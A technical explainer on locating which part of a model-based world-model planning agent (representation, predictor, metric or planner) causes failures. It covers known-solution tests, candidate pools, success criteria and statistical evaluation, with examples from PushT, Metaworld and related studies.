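# Finding the failing part of a model-based agent: separate tests of the predictor, representation, planner and metric

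## The four parts of a model-based agent and why a success rate cannot tell which one failed

A model-based agent is a program that chooses its actions by using a learned model to predict their results. In the agents discussed here, it receives a camera image of the current situation and a second image of the goal. It predicts where many possible sequences of movements would lead, then carries out one whose predicted ending is close to the goal. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), who present the *stable-worldmodel* software platform for building and testing such agents, trace the idea to control engineers of the 1960s and 1970s, who mostly wrote the equations of motion by hand or built a simulator. Recent agents use neural networks to learn the model, called a world model, from recorded images and actions.

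Such an agent has four parts:

- The representation is the vector of numbers into which an encoder network turns an image. One such vector is a latent.
- The predictor is a second network, which takes a latent and an action and outputs the next latent.
- The metric is the quantity the agent tries to make small, usually the distance between a predicted latent and the latent of the goal image.
- The planner is the search procedure that proposes action sequences, compares their costs and picks one.

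Researchers usually report a single success rate for the whole agent, the share of test episodes in which it reached its goal. A fault in any of the four parts could cause a low rate.

### One decision from image to movement

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that works in a typical way. In one of its tasks, PushT, a round pusher shoves a T-shaped block across a flat surface towards a target position. The agent makes each decision as follows.

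1. The encoder turns the current image $o_0$ and the goal image $o_g$ into latents, $\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0)$ and $z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$. Each latent has 192 numbers.
2. The planner draws 300 action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. Each sequence is a candidate. It covers five planning steps, and each planning step bundles five simulator steps, so a candidate describes 25 simulator steps. A PushT movement has two coordinates, which makes every candidate a list of 50 numbers.
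3. The predictor rolls each candidate forward, $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t)$, taking its own last output as the next input. It stops after $H$ planning steps, here five. $H$ is the planning horizon.
4. The metric gives each candidate a predicted cost, the squared distance from the last predicted latent to the goal latent:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

5. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest candidates, resets the mean and variance of the Gaussian to theirs, and draws 300 new candidates from it. On PushT it does this for 30 iterations, on the other tasks for 10.
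6. The agent executes the mean of the final distribution, takes a new image and starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method (CEM). With these settings, it scores 9,000 candidates for one PushT plan. CEM needs only the costs, not their gradients, but it is not guaranteed to find the best plan when the cost has several local minima, and it becomes harder to use as the number of action coordinates grows. The plan the agent executes is an average, so the planner may never have scored that exact sequence. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats CEM's final mean and its lowest-cost candidate as two different plans.

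Some other agents add the robot's position to the cost, with a small weight. Some sum the distance to the goal over every predicted step instead of measuring it only at the end, which penalises late arrival. The number of candidates kept also varies, and one widely used configuration keeps 10 out of 300.

### Open-loop and closed-loop execution

An agent runs open-loop if it executes its whole plan without looking again, and closed-loop if it executes part of the plan, takes a new image and plans again, which engineers call model predictive control. The predictor's errors accumulate because each prediction is made from the previous one, and a new image resets them.

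*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested the same trained model with and without replanning. Replanning raised success from 74 to 96 percent on a navigation task called Wall and from 80 to 98 percent in a maze. On PushT, success rose from 86 to 90 percent, a difference of two episodes out of 50.

Some agents fall between open-loop and closed-loop control. The LeWorldModel agent replans, but only after executing all 25 simulator steps of its plan. Most of its tasks allow 50 steps per episode, so it can replan only once. Faults are easier to find in open-loop runs because each episode has one plan and one outcome. A closed-loop agent can recover from a bad prediction and pass, or fail at its fourth decision because of a mistake in its first.

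### Agents that train a policy inside the model

Some agents search in advance. They train a policy, a network that maps a latent directly to an action, on many trajectories imagined with the world model. After training, the policy chooses actions without rolling the predictor forward. DreamerV3, the best-known system of this kind, encodes images into categorical latents, predicts future latents and rewards, and trains its policy on those predictions.

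Maes and colleagues treat both approaches as ways to find the actions with the lowest total cost under the learned predictor, so the same four questions apply to both. Do the latents hold what the task requires? Do imagined trajectories match real ones? Does the score rank outcomes correctly? Did the optimisation find the behaviour that scores best? In DreamerV3, the score is a predicted reward, not a distance to a goal latent. With a trained policy, the optimisation is a long training run, and a failed episode leaves no list of rejected candidates to examine.

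Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3 without rewards and used it as a world model for planning. The resulting agent reached every goal on Wall but only 30 percent of the goals on PushT.

### The models and the test tasks

Much of the direct evidence on locating faults comes from a few models. One of them, LeWorldModel, has about 15 million parameters and trains its encoder and predictor together, from images alone. Joint training can lead to a degenerate solution where the encoder maps every image to the same latent, so the predictor is always right. LeWorldModel prevents this with an extra training term that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution.

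*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), which also trains both networks together, with more added loss terms to prevent the same collapse. PLDM sums its cost over all predicted steps, uses a sampling planner related to CEM, and replans after every action.

DINO-WM avoids the problem by not training an encoder. It encodes images with DINOv2, an image network already trained on a very large collection of pictures, and trains only the predictor. It represents each image as a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image.

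*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from DINO-WM and varies its encoder, predictor, training and planner one at a time. It introduces the name JEPA-WMs for models that learn dynamics purely by predicting latents. Later diagnostic work, including that of Jia and colleagues, uses the trained networks, or checkpoints, released with the paper. The agents execute a 30-step plan open-loop on PushT and Wall, and replan every 15 steps on Metaworld.

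The tasks all run in simulation:

- PushT is the block-pushing task. In the DINO-WM version the pusher as well as the block must end where the goal image has it.
- TwoRoom places a dot in one of two rooms and a target in the other. The dot has to pass through the single door.
- Wall is a similar two-room task from the DINO-WM work, with a training set of purely random movements.
- Reacher is a two-joint arm in a plane. In the versions used with these models the whole arm must match the target pose, so placing the tip correctly is not enough.
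- Cube comes from the OGBench benchmark. A robot arm has to pick up a cube and put it down at a target location.
- Metaworld is a collection of robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door. Terver and colleagues collected training data on 42 of them and tested planning on two, reaching a point with and without a wall in the way.

Researchers often take an episode's start and goal from the same recorded trajectory. The goal is then certain to be reachable, because the recorded actions are one way to reach it. In the LeWorldModel tests on TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube, the start and goal are 25 steps apart.

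### The metric and the success criterion

The planner minimises the metric, but the success criterion, a pass-or-fail rule in the units of the environment, determines whether the episode succeeds. The planner has no access to this rule. In TwoRoom, as Sobal and colleagues defined it, an episode succeeds if the dot comes within 1.4 pixels of the target on an image 64 pixels wide. The metric, the squared distance between two latents, is not measured in pixels.

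PushT has two success criteria. Full success requires the joint position error of the pusher and block to be within 20 units on a canvas 512 units wide. Object success ignores the pusher and requires the block to end within 20 units and 20 degrees of its goal. When Jia and colleagues executed the candidate plan that CEM ranked best on each of 64 PushT tasks with DINO-WM, 53 runs (83 percent) met the object criterion and 44 (69 percent) met the full one, though the agent and its plans were identical.

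The two can also diverge close to the goal. Terver and colleagues found that Metaworld arms planning from images alone got near the target and then oscillated there. Small physical displacements near the goal barely changed the distance between latents, so the metric gave the planner almost no guidance over the last stretch, where the success criterion is strictest.

### One failure with four possible causes

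Suppose the block in a PushT episode has to slide to the right and turn by 40 degrees. It ends in the right place but has not turned. Its 40-degree error exceeds the 20-degree limit, so the episode counts as a failure.

The predictor may be at fault. For example, the plan pushes one arm of the T off-centre, and the predictor outputs the latent of a block that has turned 40 degrees, but in the simulator the pusher slips along the edge and the block slides without turning. The remedy is a better predictor, perhaps one trained on more recordings of contact.

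The encoder may instead produce nearly the same latent for the turned and the unturned block. The predictor then forecasts that latent correctly, and the cost is close to zero. No planner or predictor can recover an angle that the latents do not contain, so the agent needs a different encoder or a different way of training it.

A third possibility is that the latents contain the angle, but in only a few of their 192 coordinates, while the position of the pusher affects many. The squared distance counts every coordinate equally. It is 0.20 for a plan that leaves the pusher in the right place and the block unturned, and 0.30 for a plan that turns the block but leaves the pusher slightly off. The planner correctly returns the first plan because its distance is smaller. In this case the encoder and predictor don't need to change, but the metric needs new weights or a learned replacement.

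Finally, the other three parts may work well while the planner's search misses a good plan. To turn the block, the pusher must go round it and push from the far side, which would have a cost of 0.02. Few random candidates take that route, so after several iterations the Gaussian has narrowed around direct pushes with a cost of 0.20. Sampling more candidates or starting the search from a recorded demonstration might help.

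All four episodes end with the same picture and count as zero in the success rate. A wrong guess about which part failed wastes a lot of work. Replacing the encoder also means retraining the predictor, which works in the encoder's latents, and if the search was at fault, the new agent may fail in the same way. Enlarging the search takes less work, but with a faulty predictor it mostly finds more plans whose outcomes the predictor overrates.

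### The same ambiguity in published results

A planner needs only a cost for each candidate from the world model, so the *stable-worldmodel* software keeps the two separate. Researchers can then swap the planner or the metric without changing the trained networks. Terver and colleagues did this with their DINO-WM baseline, and the table gives its success rates in percent. L2 is the usual distance based on squared differences, and L1 is the sum of absolute differences. NeverGrad is a library of search methods, used here to sample candidates as CEM does. Adam improves a single plan by following the gradient of the cost.

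| Planner and metric | Wall | Metaworld reach |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, L2 | 64.1 | 44.8 |
| CEM, L1 | 48.7 | 45.1 |
| NeverGrad, L2 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| Adam, L2 | 0.1 | 62.0 |

Each task used the same encoder and predictor in every row. Anyone who had tried only Adam would have concluded that the model was bad on Wall and good on Metaworld.

LeWorldModel's results on TwoRoom show how hard it is to identify the failing part from a success rate. The agent did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM on this task, even though it is the simplest in the paper. Maes and colleagues suggest at one point that the Gaussian training term is poorly suited to such a simple environment and leaves the latents less well structured, which would be a fault of the representation. Elsewhere they report that a small network can read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's latents as accurately as from PLDM's, and they conclude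 that the cause lies in the predictor or the planning procedure. The success rate is consistent with both explanations, and also with a third, that the latents contain the position but the distances between them are a poor guide to the goal.

Measuring the predictor alone does not settle such cases, because low prediction error need not mean good control. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this across several of these models. The planner's own output does not help much either. Jia and colleagues point out that it does not record whether the candidates included a successful plan, or whether a plan it never tried would have had a lower cost. Finding out either requires further tests on the failed episode.

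## Preparing a fair test and choosing the order of tests

The tester narrows the fault down to one part by asking three questions about a failed episode, then checks the answer by replacing that part. The tester needs the planner's candidate action sequences with their predicted costs, and a known solution, meaning an action sequence that has been shown to solve the task, such as the recorded actions that led to the goal image.

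1. Is the predicted cost of the known solution lower than that of every candidate the planner tried? If yes, the planner missed a plan it would have chosen, so the search needs examining.
2. If no, does the same metric rank real outcomes correctly? The tester executes the candidates, encodes the images that result and computes the distance to the goal again, which gives the real-outcome cost. If this cost ranks the candidates well, the ordering was lost in prediction and the predictor needs examining.
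3. If the metric ranks even real outcomes badly, can a small network read the needed information, such as the angle of the block, from the latent? If yes, the information is there and the metric ignores it. If no, the representation lacks it.
4. Does success rise when the tester replaces only the suspect part, ideally with an error-free version? If it does not, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete.

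Tests that need little computation and no extra labelled data come early. Scoring a known solution takes one more pass through the predictor, while ranking real outcomes can take hundreds of simulator runs per episode. Reading information from latents requires labelled states, and replacing a part of the agent requires a new evaluation.

Each answer applies to one failure, and the next episode may fail for another reason. Jia and colleagues therefore label every failure separately and describe a setting by its most common label. They also warn that when a plan fails because of its score, the search can have missed a good plan as well.

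A test may show that one part causes only some of the failure. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) measures how good the choice is when candidates are selected by their score, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than random. On PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze, replacing predicted outcomes with real ones improved JEPA-WM's result from 0.61 to 0.06, so the predictor was causing most of the error. On PushT, the same change improved the result only from 0.58 to 0.53, which points to the metric or the representation.

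### Running someone else's model first

When new test code gives a low success rate, a tester cannot tell whether the agent or the test is at fault. The best way to check the test code is to reproduce a published result with the published weights. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, did this for LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where the original paper reports about 87 percent success. The released configuration file places the goal 25 frames ahead and allows 50 steps. Under these settings, the agent with the released weights reached 42 of 50 goals (84 percent). The original paper's appendix instead gives 100 frames and 150 steps, and under those settings the same agent reached only 7 of 50 (14 percent).

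An earlier attempt had produced a success rate of 46 percent because Singh's code passed actions to the model at the wrong scale. The run finished normally and every check passed, but 22 of the 27 failed episodes ended farther from the goal than they began. This pattern revealed the error because it is what would happen if the model underestimated how far each action moves the dot.

Singh also got invalid planning results for three training runs because the agents were tested in a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom. The copy looked almost the same as the real environment, but latents from its images were about 25 times farther from the training latents than the training latents were from one another. Agents did worse in the copy than random movement. A test that read the dot's position from the latents kept showing near-perfect accuracy because it used images from the real environment. Singh's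 code now measures this distance before every evaluation and stops if it is too large.

Normalisation layers also need checking. They rescale a network's internal values, and after training they use stored averages to do so. Stale averages inflated Singh's validation loss by a factor of up to 300. Comparing the loss in training mode and evaluation mode on the same data reveals this problem. Small changes in the averages can also affect planning. Refreshing them in a sound checkpoint moved its loss by less than 2 percent but changed the outcome of 7 of 50 episodes.

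### Replays and trivial baselines

Every known solution has to pass the success criterion when the tester replays it from the restored start. If one fails, comparing it with the planner's candidates is meaningless. Jia and colleagues replayed the recorded actions for their official PushT episodes and reached the exact goal state in all 192 runs. On Wall, where the environment samples its own goals and no recording exists, they wrote a path through the door for each of 64 tasks and checked that it worked.

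The solution must also fit within the planning horizon. The official Metaworld test places the goal 100 simulator steps ahead, but the planner predicts only 30. An expert's first 30 actions therefore need not score better than other action sequences, and in 44 failures Jia and colleagues found that they never scored better than the planner's candidates. This result mainly reflects a goal beyond the planning horizon, although it looks like a scoring failure. They built new tasks from 30-step stretches of the recordings, using the end of each stretch as the goal.

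Restoring a state can introduce small errors. Resetting PushT advances the physics by one step, which shifts the pusher by about one unit. Zhang and Li found that repeated Metaworld episodes were not bit-for-bit identical, so they scored and executed all candidates of an episode in one run and checked that the first actions led to the logged state. On Wall, two of their 64 hand-built candidates caused a division by zero in the simulator and had no valid outcome, so they excluded both from every episode.

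Testing a plan that does nothing shows how much of a task is already solved at the start. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, Jia and colleagues found that standing still solved 69 of 90 tasks. Only 9 of the tasks required the object to move more than a centimetre. The planner solved 75 tasks (83 percent) with one model and 80 (89 percent) with another, which would look like strong results without the idle baseline.

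Random actions provide a second baseline. They reached 9 of 50 goals in Singh's 25-frame TwoRoom test, so the released model's 42 is well above chance. At 100 frames and 50 steps they reached none, and a baseline of zero cannot show whether one group of episodes is harder than another.

### Fixed candidates for every scorer

A fair comparison of two agents gives both the same starts, goals, random seeds and search budget. The budget alone can make a large difference to the success rate. With the same JEPA-WM model on PushT, Zhang and Li got 12.5 percent success from a single plan when CEM scored 320 candidates and 67.4 percent when it scored 9,000. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) therefore counts a failure as a search error only if another planner would avoid it with the same model, planning objective and budget.

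Equal budgets are not enough to make a comparison of predictors or metrics fair, because CEM uses their scores to decide where to sample next. Suppose a new predictor raises success from 60 to 70 percent. It may rank plans better, or it may have led CEM to sample a region with more good plans, where the old predictor would have ranked plans just as well. With replanning, the two agents also reach different states, so they face different decisions.

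Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, separate these effects with fixed pools of candidates. They run the planner once from each state, freeze its last population, draw 128 candidates from it and execute every one in the simulator. Each model then scores the same 128 candidates, so any difference comes from the scoring, and the recorded outcomes show how good each model's choice was. A separate run of the whole agent is still needed to tell whether better scoring leads to more success.

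The choice of candidate pool affects the result, so a tester should report where the candidates came from. On a Metaworld task, Zhang and Li's measure was 0.25 for simple hand-built sequences, 0.94 for the planner's final candidates and 1.99 for recorded sequences, where the model's top-ranked candidate was worse than a random pick. Final CEM candidates are hard to rank because the search has already made them similar. Min and colleagues had models from four other families score candidates proposed by LeWorldModel's planner. This gives every model the same candidates to score, but the other models' own searches might produce quite different plans.

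A pool also needs a spread of outcomes. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) compared predicted costs with simulator costs for 64 candidates per scene. On easy scenes, the simulator costs spread over 145 pixels, and a modified LeWorldModel reached a rank correlation of 0.84. On harder scenes, the same number of actions moved the object by a median of 2.6 pixels, which left little difference between candidates to rank, and the correlation was 0.12.

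### How many episodes are enough

In one of Singh's TwoRoom tests the agent reached 13 of 50 goals. The observed rate is 26 percent, but a different draw of 50 episodes could easily have given 20 or 34 percent. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ episodes, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

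With $\hat p = 0.26$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from about 16 to 40 percent. Small tests give much wider intervals. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, reports that when the success rate is near 50 percent, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way for 10 episodes and 10 points for 100.

Comparing two agents on separate sets of episodes takes even more data. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent requires about 356 episodes per agent. Running both agents on the same tasks usually takes fewer episodes, because tasks that both solve or both fail drop out of the comparison.

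The exact McNemar test uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. Suppose planner A alone solves 8 tasks and planner B alone solves 2. If the planners were equally good, each of these 10 tasks would be a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{2}}{2^{10}} = \frac{112}{1024} \approx 0.11$$

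If one agent solves 8 tasks that the other fails, and fails 2 that the other solves, the evidence that it is better is weak, even though it leads by 12 points on 50 tasks. Even a split of 5 to 0 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. Singh got that split when a retrained model reached 47 of 50 goals and the released model reached 42, and did not claim an improvement.

For a difference between two success rates, an interval is more informative than a p-value. *Counterfactual Planning Gap* compares a planner using a simulator's true dynamics with the same planner using a learned model. On a two-link pendulum swing-up task, the planner succeeded in 3 of 10 episodes with the true dynamics and in none with the learned model. The usual formula assigns no uncertainty to 0 out of 10, so the paper adds one success and one failure to each group before computing the interval. The interval ran from -6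 to +56 percentage points, so it did not establish a difference. With 150 episodes per group, the planner succeeded 40 times with the true dynamics and never with the learned model, and the interval narrowed to between 19 and 33 points.

### Episodes that are not independent

These formulas treat episodes as independent, but episodes cut from the same recording share a layout and are often similarly difficult. The 96 official PushT episodes come from only 21 trajectories, about 4.6 episodes each. If outcomes within a trajectory had a correlation of 0.3, the 96 episodes would carry roughly as much information as $96 / (1 + 3.6 \times 0.3) \approx 46$ independent ones.

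Jia and colleagues resample whole trajectories because results from the same trajectory are not independent. They draw 21 trajectories at random with replacement, recompute the difference between two planners, repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results. Min and colleagues likewise resample whole starting states, since 300 candidates from one start are not 300 independent tests.

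The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the strength of evidence for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, however many trials each one gets. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, each job starts from the state the previous job left, so the unit is the whole run.

Running more episodes doesn't make up for testing only one trained model. Singh preregistered an experiment with 110 pairs of TwoRoom goals matched for distance. The agent reached 79 percent of the goals in its own room and 40 percent of those behind the wall (p ≈ $3 \times 10^{-8}$). Correcting the scale of the actions cut the gap from 39 points to 13. With another checkpoint, the gap was -6 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

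### Development tasks and predictions fixed in advance

A diagnosis involves many choices, such as which failures to examine, which candidates to keep and what threshold to set for good ranking. Anyone who makes these choices while looking at the results will tend to find a pattern. The usual safeguard is to make the choices using development tasks, then test the finished procedure once on held-out tasks.

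Near-copies have to stay on the same side of the split. The public PushT data contain 101 noisy variants of each demonstration, so Jia and colleagues kept all variants of a demonstration together. While exploring, they happened to find that averaging retrieved demonstrations worked well on 168 Metaworld tasks, so they reclassified those tasks as development tasks and generated 168 new ones for the real test.

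Writing predictions down before a test prevents the tester from explaining any result as the expected one. Lu and colleagues fixed nine hypotheses before they executed the candidates in their test pools. Jia and colleagues registered two predictions about starting CEM from demonstrations on Metaworld with DINO-WM, and reported that both failed. A useful prediction includes a number and the conclusion the tester will draw if the result falls on the other side of it.

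Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Among 80 comparisons with no real differences, about four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Min and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for all 80 comparisons in their main test.

### When the environment cannot be reset

Nobody can return a real robot, its objects and its lighting to exactly the same state 300 times. Some simulators have the same limitation. *MA-WAM* (2026), a study of planning for several agents at once, executed all candidates from a shared state only in settings that allowed restoration. Recorded data can partly make up for this, but they contain only the outcome of the action the robot took in each situation.

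| Test | What remains possible with recorded data |
|---|---|
| Known solution against the planner's candidates | Score the recorded actions and the candidates with the model. This needs no robot, provided the recording reached its goal. |
| Accuracy of the predictor | Compare predictions with what followed the recorded actions. Errors on other actions stay hidden. |
| Ranking of real outcomes | Compare the metric with known distances between recorded states. The outcomes of untried candidates are missing. |
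| Information in the latents | Read out logged robot positions. Object positions need extra sensors or hand labelling. |
| Replacement of one part | Swap the planner or metric and run new trials. An error-free predictor is not available. |

The ranking of actions also holds in a weaker form. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used 2,958 real-robot recordings to check whether the model scored the recorded actions better than random alternatives.

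Another substitute is to run the planner on a recorded start and goal and measure how far its actions differ from the recorded ones. *CAPE* (2026) does this with recordings from the DROID robot dataset. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a similar test for a Franka robot arm and reports a strong correlation with success on the real robot. However, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a study of six robot-policy checkpoints in which action error had an average correlation of only 0.31 with real success, compared with 0.92 for a visually matched simulator. One reason is that a task often has several good solutions, and a planner gets a bad score if it finds one that differs from the recording. Action matching is therefore better suited to discarding poor variants than to locating a fault.

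Trials on the robot itself should alternate between the agents within one session, from starts that match as closely as possible. *Mulligan* (2026), a method for training robots on real hardware, follows this practice. It cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in 0 of 8 from the same starts after an unrelated change in the laboratory. If a second policy had been tested only after that change, its results could not have been compared fairly with those first 20 trials.

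Robot time is expensive, so a tester may want to stop as soon as one agent is clearly ahead. But checking an ordinary p-value after every trial produces too many false positives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers sequential tests that allow for repeated checking, and reduces the number of trials further by grading partial success. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones while keeping the confidence interval valid for the real robot.

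## Did the planner miss a good plan or did the score reject it?

A planner can return a bad plan because no good plan was among its candidates, or because a bad plan had a lower predicted cost than a good one. The known-solution test separates these cases by scoring an action sequence that solves the task. Let $c(a)$ be the predicted cost of a plan $a$, $\bar a$ the known solution and $\mathcal C$ the set of candidates that the planner evaluated. In a search failure, the known solution is cheaper than every candidate:

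$$c(\bar a) < \min_{a \in \mathcal C} c(a)$$

Any other failure, including one with a tie, is a scoring failure.

Jia and colleagues give an example of each failure, using a score where lower is better. In one PushT episode, the known solution scored 0.091 and the best recorded candidate scored 0.33. The known solution would have ranked first if CEM had sampled it, so the search was at fault. In a Metaworld episode where the arm had to open a door, CEM's lowest-scoring candidate scored 0.79 and the known solution scored 1.00, but the candidate left the door half open. Here the known solution would have lost even if CEM had sampled it.

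The planner has to save the score of every candidate, because the best one may come from an early iteration. The known solution must be scored with the same code, action scaling and planning horizon as the candidates. Recomputing some of the stored scores is a quick way to check this. When Jia and colleagues did so, the new scores matched the stored ones bit for bit on all 64 of their PushT development tasks.

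### Search errors in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced the same question earlier. A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible output sentence. There are far too many sentences to check, so most systems use beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings. When the output is poor, beam search may have dropped a more probable sentence, or the model may have assigned the poor sentence the highest probability.

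In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) looked for search errors by having a single translation model score its own 50 best outputs and the 50 best from a stronger system, an ensemble. On telephone conversations, the model's top choice from the ensemble's list outscored the top choice from its own list in only 2.5 percent of cases. They concluded that existing search algorithms were sufficient. However, this method detects a search error only if the second system finds a sentence that the first model scores higher.

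*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) removed that restriction with an exact search. Each added word lowers a sentence's probability, so the search can abandon any beginning that is less probable than the best complete sentence found so far. This is too slow for practical translation, but it always finds the highest-scoring output. Beam search with ten beginnings missed that output for 57.7 percent of 2,169 English sentences translated into German.

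For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the highest-scoring output was an empty translation. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had produced usable translations largely because it missed the highest-scoring outputs.

In a further experiment, Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the output to the length of the human translation, which was computationally feasible for 48 percent of the sentences. On these, exact search reached a BLEU score of 37.9, slightly above beam search's 37.0. Much of the problem was therefore how the model scored short translations relative to long ones.

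A planner that chooses continuous movements cannot run an exact search of this kind. The substitute is to score one plan that is known to work. This can reveal that the planner missed a plan with a better score, but it cannot show that the best-scoring plan is a good one.

### Ng's verification test and the helicopter

The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes this comparison in a draft textbook, *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), as the "Optimization Verification test". His first example is a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The search algorithm is at fault if the correct sentence has a higher score than the output; otherwise, the scoring function is. Ng recommends repeating the test for every error in a development set and counting how many errors have each cause. The reference answer only has to be better than the system's output, not the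 best possible.

In the book's helicopter example, a learning algorithm lands a helicopter with the engine off, but less well than a human pilot. The tester computes the reward for the algorithm's trajectory and the pilot's. If the pilot's reward is higher, the algorithm has failed to maximise the reward. If it is equal or lower, the reward function is wrong, because it fails to favour the better landing.

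The book's version leaves out a check that appears in Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. There the algorithm trains a controller in a simulator, with the squared distance from the desired position as the cost $J$. The controller should fly well if the simulator is accurate, the algorithm really minimises $J$, and a low $J$ means good flight. The slides test these assumptions in order:

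1. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter, the simulator is at fault.
2. Otherwise, if the human pilot has a lower $J$ than the controller, the learning algorithm is at fault.
3. Otherwise, the cost function is at fault.

These slides are undated, but *Lecture 19* (2009), a recorded lecture with the same title, already lists debugging reinforcement learning as a topic.

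The helicopter's controller is a trained policy, so the same test works for agents that don't produce a list of candidate plans. The tester compares the known solution with the policy's own output.

In a model-based agent, the predictor replaces the simulator, and skipping the first check can lead a tester to blame the wrong part. In the door example, the predicted cost of CEM's candidate was 0.79. When Jia and colleagues executed the candidate and encoded the resulting image, the real-outcome cost was 1.67. The known solution reaches the goal exactly, so its real-outcome cost is 0. The metric therefore ranks the two plans correctly when given real images, and the error is in the predictions, but a tester who looked only at the predicted costs might have replaced the metric.

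### Twenty failures on PushT

Jia and colleagues first ran the test on 64 PushT development tasks with DINO-WM. For each task, they saved 900 of CEM's 9,000 candidates, 300 from each of the first, fifteenth and last iterations, and executed all 900 in the simulator. They did the same for a second version of CEM, and the 115,200 executions took about eight minutes in total.

CEM's final candidate with the lowest predicted cost met the full success criterion on 44 tasks and failed on 20. Only 3 of the 20 failures had a successful plan among the 900 candidates, so perfect selection from these candidates would have raised the total only to 47. Jia and colleagues also trained 20 models to rerank the candidates, using the real outcomes as labels, and none did better than ranking by predicted cost.

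The known solution scored better than all 900 candidates in 17 of the 20 failures. The other 3, the scoring failures, were the only ones with a successful plan among the candidates. Comparing scores and checking for a successful candidate therefore divided the failures in the same way.

In another check, Jia and colleagues added 100 slightly altered copies of the known solution to each task's candidates. Selecting by the same predicted cost then gave a successful plan on 63 of the 64 tasks. This can't be used as a planner because it requires the solution in advance, but it shows that the score could distinguish good plans when they were among the candidates.

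The results in other settings fell into two groups. The Metaworld tasks here are the 30-step versions, whose goals lie within the planning horizon. V-JEPA-2-AC has a billion parameters and was trained on recordings from real robots.

| Setting | Model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| PushT, official episodes | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, official episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
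| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

Even a small search produced scoring failures on Metaworld. On 28 development tasks, Jia and colleagues cut CEM from 300 candidates per iteration to 30, for a total of 450. CEM then solved fewer tasks, but every failure was still a scoring failure.

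### Why the score fails on Metaworld

To find out whether the predictor or the metric was responsible, Jia and colleagues executed several plans for each of the 112 Metaworld tasks. They computed two costs for each plan, one from the predicted outcome and one from the real outcome, and used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well each cost separated successful plans from failed ones.

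For a cost, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{success}} < c_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{success}} = c_{\text{failure}})$$

Suppose three successful plans score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two failed plans score 0.5 and 0.9, where lower is better. The successful plan has the lower score in five of the six success-failure pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that failures tend to score lower than successes.

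With DINO-WM on Metaworld, excluding the known solutions, the AUROC was 0.94 for costs computed from real outcomes and 0.54 for costs computed from predicted outcomes. The two sets of costs used the same metric and differed only in the source of the latents, so the drop in AUROC came from the predictor.

This figure pools plans from different tasks, but a planner only compares plans for the same task. Jia and colleagues therefore also compared successful and failed plans in pairs from the same task. The successful plan had the lower real-outcome cost in 98 percent of 450 pairs, but the lower predicted cost in only 25 percent. The 25 percent figure is worse than chance because CEM had picked some of these plans for their low predicted cost, and many of them failed.

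CEM's lowest-cost candidates had a median predicted cost of 0.32 and a median real-outcome cost of 0.63. The known solutions had a median predicted cost of 0.58, although their real-outcome cost was 0. The predictions therefore underestimated the cost of CEM's plans and overestimated the cost of the plans that worked.

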